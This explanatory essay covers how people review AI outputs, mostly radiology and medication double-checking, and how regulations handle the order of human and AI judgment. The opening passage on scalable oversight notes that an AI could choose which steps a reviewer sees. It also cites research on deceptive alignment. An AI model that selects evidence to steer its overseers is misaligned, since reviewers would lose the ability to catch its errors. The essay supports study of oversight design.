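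A reviewer can also check single steps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI consultants jointly reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, and reports that this helps most when the judge is much weaker than the consultants. A radiologist who can't weigh two arguments about a rare disease may be able to confirm whether a shadow was already present on last year's scan. Checking quotations against their sources is similar. Seeing evidence without a verdict helped Google DeepMind's raters until they became more experienced.

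*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two error rates that the value of such checks depends on. One is how often a check would pass a false claim even if the reviewer did it properly, and the other is how often she does it wrongly. If the first is 30% and the second 10%, a false claim would get through one check at most 40% of the time, and through four independent checks less than 3% of the time. The extra checks may add very little if one misunderstanding spoils all four, or if the AI chooses which steps she sees.

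A reviewer's own observations are more independent of the AI than her reasoning about the AI's evidence is. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something that isn't in any record. In Amin and colleagues' model, such information keeps her overlap with the AI low, and the overlap barely changes as the AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same sources. The overlap would rise if the hospital gave the AI new sources, such as a camera in the examination room.

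People may also keep an advantage in recognising when an AI is misleading them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people were right and the model wrong relatively often on questions about deceptive alignment, where an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. On questions about bias and fairness, the reverse was more common. A reviewer who is the weaker judge of most of an AI's work may therefore still be worth asking about some of it, if the organisation has measured where the two disagree and which one turns out to be right.

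## Whether reviewers stay independent in daily work

In laboratory studies of the judge-first order, participants must record their own answer before the screen shows them the AI's. A hospital can set up its software the same way, but reviewers can still enter an answer without thinking about the case. A radiologist with a long queue could enter "clear" for every scan and wait for the AI's reading before considering it properly. If 10 in every 1,000 scans show cancer, 990 of these first answers would be right, so the hospital would notice the problem only if it checked how many cancers they had caught.

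There appear to be no published figures on how often radiologists who are supposed to judge first do so. Even in Everett and colleagues' supervised trial, six physicians sometimes departed from the procedure. The best evidence on how reviewers behave under workload comes from studies of reading time and from hospital wards, where nurses have double-checked each other's work for decades.

### How much time judging first adds

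Reading a scan unaided and then reviewing it with the AI's output should take a radiologist longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of lung scan studies, estimates that consulting the AI after an unaided reading added 78 seconds per case, while having it on screen from the start saved 11 seconds. At 50 scans a day, the extra 78 seconds would add up to more than an hour. But the first estimate rests on three studies and the second on two, and both could be due to chance.

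In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, a randomised trial in fetal ultrasound, the median time per image was 6 seconds without AI, 7 seconds with the AI's output shown from the start, and 11 seconds when specialists consulted it afterwards.

People also work faster when they can see another person's findings. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports on four radiologists in a British lung screening trial. Their average times ranged from 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per case when they read independently, and from 6.2 to 8.6 minutes when they had a radiographer's reading available. The slowest radiologist saved almost four minutes per case, while the fastest saved almost nothing.

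Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists took no longer when they judged before seeing the AI's answer, but they then changed almost none of their answers, which may be why the second look added no time.

The extra time may improve accuracy somewhat. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a 2023 review, found two studies that compared the two orders for detecting lung nodules. Radiologists caught about 2 percentage points more nodules when they consulted the AI after their own reading. The review nevertheless describes showing the AI's output from the start as much more feasible in practice, because radiologists have full schedules. If a hospital requires a first answer but allows no extra time, that answer will probably suffer, as it did among Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists when they had only 10 seconds per image.

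### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details without hearing what their colleague found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by naming the drug and dose. The second nurse is in much the same position as a radiologist who sees the AI's reading first.

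In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them. The policy set out the steps in detail and told nurses not to share information that could influence the second check.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
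| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Even though the nurses knew somebody was watching, they almost never did their double checks independently. Because they did nearly all of the checks, a hospital that looked only at signatures would have seen excellent compliance.

The primed checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These rates are high because the researchers counted departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. There were only 36 independent checks, too few for the researchers to tell whether they worked better.

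For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416. These doses had fewer errors than the rest, 29 per 100 compared with 37, although nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years of experience were more likely to ask for a check, so they may have asked when they felt unsure. A second opinion may help more when the person asking has a particular doubt. But the doses nurses chose to check may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

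An early randomised trial in a working hospital found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without it. A later systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to say whether double-checking prevents errors. Nurses carried out the required checks for 52% to 97% of doses, depending on the study, and only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

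*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 publications on why nurses skip double checks or cut them short. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, having no free colleague and believing the check was unnecessary. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some studies, but Zhao and colleagues found few good evaluations. They also warn that a documented check may not have been independent.

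*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that nurses on children's wards used primed checks, in which the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer, as a quick way to supply the second signature the rules required. The researchers call the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating a check on an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A radiologist could easily come to see as little point in checking an AI that is right 95% of the time.

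In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, hospital staff prepared an opioid and looked for planted hazards. They carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and fewer than half double-checked the dose.

Showing a radiologist the AI's answer only after she has recorded her own avoids some of these problems. With software controlling the order, the check doesn't depend on a colleague being free or not revealing the AI's answer early. But she still faces the same time pressure and may feel just as strongly that the check is unnecessary.

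### When reviewers expect somebody else to catch their mistakes

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested what independent checks achieve when nurses perform them. In 41 simulations, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with an independent double check.

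| | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years of experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years of experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, but only the experienced nurses benefited. The apparent decline among the less experienced nurses could be due to chance. The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

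The two nurses together found 78% of the errors. If each had missed 33.7% and those misses had been independent, both would have missed about 11%, and the pair would have found 89%. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, like the inputs on which several of Knight and Leveson's programs failed.

Another reason is that some nurses tried less hard when they knew a colleague would check after them, which psychologists call social loafing. The effect was strongest among less experienced nurses, who found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. It occurred even though the first nurse had not seen the second nurse's answer.

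This is the closest evidence on what may happen to a radiologist who judges first every day and knows that the AI's reading will follow. Her first answer would be free of the AI's influence but less careful than if nobody were going to check it. She could look at the scan again before her final answer, but by then she would have seen the AI's reading. The comparison is imperfect because the nurses worked with a colleague, and only for two hours. People might rely more on an AI they know to be very accurate, or less if they feel the final responsibility is theirs alone.

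*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) tests whether good experiences with an AI make people easier to mislead, even when they judge first. Data collection is finished, but the results have not been posted. Rønning gave people in leadership roles three business problems. Half of them received good AI advice on the first two, always after giving their own answer, and the other half received none. On the third, everyone answered first and then saw misleading advice to spend another $10 million on a failing project. Rønning recruited 102 eligible leaders instead of the planned 200, so the study may be too small to detect a modest effect.

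### When a team gets the advice early

Reviewers often work in teams, for example when several doctors discuss a difficult case. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's advice. Teams that received the advice earlier made better decisions because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into working out together what the problem was about and how the available clues related to the outcome.

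In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made the teams perform worse, because they relied on it more and had done less of the thinking that might have exposed its mistakes. As with single reviewers, an order that increases reliance on the AI helps only if the AI is good enough.

The INSEAD researchers argue that delaying the advice helps teams build expertise over the long term. That is plausible, but two laboratory experiments provide little evidence about effects over years.

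### Learning from the AI

A hospital needs reviewers who can still judge well without the AI. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how using an AI affects beginners. At a teaching hospital in China, medical students with no radiology training attended a one-hour lecture and a short workshop, then judged whether growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous. The AI marked the growth and gave a probability of cancer, and it was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

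In one of the two experiments, 240 students judged the last 15 scans without AI. Accuracy on these scans was 88% among students who had used the AI for the first 15, 82% among those who had seen its output only in the workshop, and 78% among those who had never had its help. Using the AI had improved the students' own judgment, at least for the next 15 scans.

The benefit may come from the information in the AI's answers. A student who sees mostly correct answers to 15 cases learns something about what cancer looks like, and the comparison group received no such information. Feedback from a teacher might have helped just as much. The experiment also can't show whether an experienced radiologist gains or loses skill over years of daily use, since she has more skill to lose than a student and less to learn from the AI. Google DeepMind's raters no longer benefited from the AI's evidence once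 they had more practice.

### Whether several reviewers count as several checks

If every radiologist in a department uses the same AI, they may start to make the same mistakes, and a second or third opinion would then add little. He et al. tested this by grouping students who had worked separately into hypothetical three-member committees that decided by majority vote. The last column of the table shows how accurate the committees would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

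| When students had the AI's help | One student | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment, 336 students* | | | |
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| While judging the scans | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| In the workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| In the workshop and while judging | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| *Second experiment, last 15 scans, all unaided* | | | |
| Never | 78% | 82% | 87% |
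| While judging the first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| In the workshop only | 82% | 86% | 92% |

Without AI, committees in the first experiment gained 2 of the 8 points that independent errors would have given them. When students had the AI's help while judging, committees gained 8 of a possible 10 points, because sharing an AI made the students' errors less alike. Students who had the AI's help only in the workshop became more accurate individually, but their errors became no more independent.

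He and colleagues suggest that working with the AI helped students develop their own ways of judging. A simpler explanation is that the AI corrected a mistake most beginners made. Committees without AI called 42% of the harmless growths cancerous, compared with 13% when students had the AI's help while judging. Once that shared mistake became less common, the remaining errors were more varied. Experienced radiologists probably share fewer such mistakes, so an AI might not make their errors more varied and could make them less so.

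When students had the AI only while judging, their committees missed 22% of the cancers, compared with 18% for committees without AI. The committees with AI were still more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms.

A hospital that wants its staff to check the AI most needs to know whether they tend to miss the same AI errors. Students who had the AI only while judging accepted its wrong answers 33% of the time. If each student's mistakes were independent of the others', a majority vote of three students would accept about 25% of the wrong answers. If they tended to miss the same errors, a committee might be hardly better than one student. The committee results don't show which is the case, because they cover all the scans and the AI got most of those right.

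### What patients think of the order

Patients may care about the order too. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of the images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second of two experiments, with 570 participants, the doctor saw the AI's output either with the images or after making an assessment. Participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7.

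| | AI's output seen with the images | AI's output seen after the doctor's own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| AI also suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

The average was 5.17 when the doctor used no AI. People trusted the decision less when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, but not when the doctor made an assessment first. Many participants said they worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the AI or be misled by its errors. The order had less effect on whether participants would follow the doctor's advice.

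The participants were 25 years old on average and judged a written description. The researchers excluded those who had not noticed whether the doctor assessed the case first. In a real clinic, patients usually can't see what was on the doctor's screen or when. If a doctor states her own view before opening the AI's result, the patient can see the order, and she may find it harder to give a placeholder answer instead of a real assessment.

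The order could also affect how people assign blame. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public judged an imaginary malpractice case against a doctor who had wrongly disagreed with an AI. They judged the doctor more harshly if she had read the scan only once, with the AI's advice, than if she had read it first without the advice and then again with it.

### What the rules require

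Neither the European Union's AI Act nor US guidance on imaging software requires reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer. Schaffernak and colleagues note that there is no established or regulated standard for how clinicians should work with such systems.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. It does not specify how to achieve this. An organisation might try to comply with on-screen warnings or training, but these tend to do little to reduce automation bias.

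The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a system that matches faces from a camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

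Even where the requirement applies, it only separates the two people from each other. Both still start from a match the AI has proposed, as in the AI-first order. That match may lead them to agree even if they never speak, because even random similarity scores can change how alike two faces look to people.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's amendment to the Act, which mainly moves deadlines, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk AI will apply to stand-alone systems, including biometric identification, from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in other products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

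The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives non-binding guidance to makers of software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. The guidance distinguishes second-reader software, which the clinician consults after finishing an ordinary reading, from concurrent software, whose output is available at any time. The distinction also applies to software that helps characterise what a clinician has found. *From X-Rays to AI* gives the example of QuantX, which the FDA authorised in 2017 as a second reader for breast MRI.

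The guidance recommends testing each product in the way clinicians are meant to use it. For second-reader software, clinicians read each case unaided and can see the software's marks immediately afterward. For concurrent software, they read the cases with and without it in separate sessions, at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. A manufacturer that wants to sell software as a second reader has to show that it helps people who have already made their own judgment. But the guidance covers manufacturers' evidence and does not set the order hospitals must follow. A radiologist who turns on second-reader marks before reading the scan is using the software in a way its maker may never have tested.

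Social loafing could also distort the tests by lowering clinicians' unaided scores, which would make the software seem to help more than it does. Manufacturers could measure this effect by having clinicians read some of the cases in a session where they expect no help.
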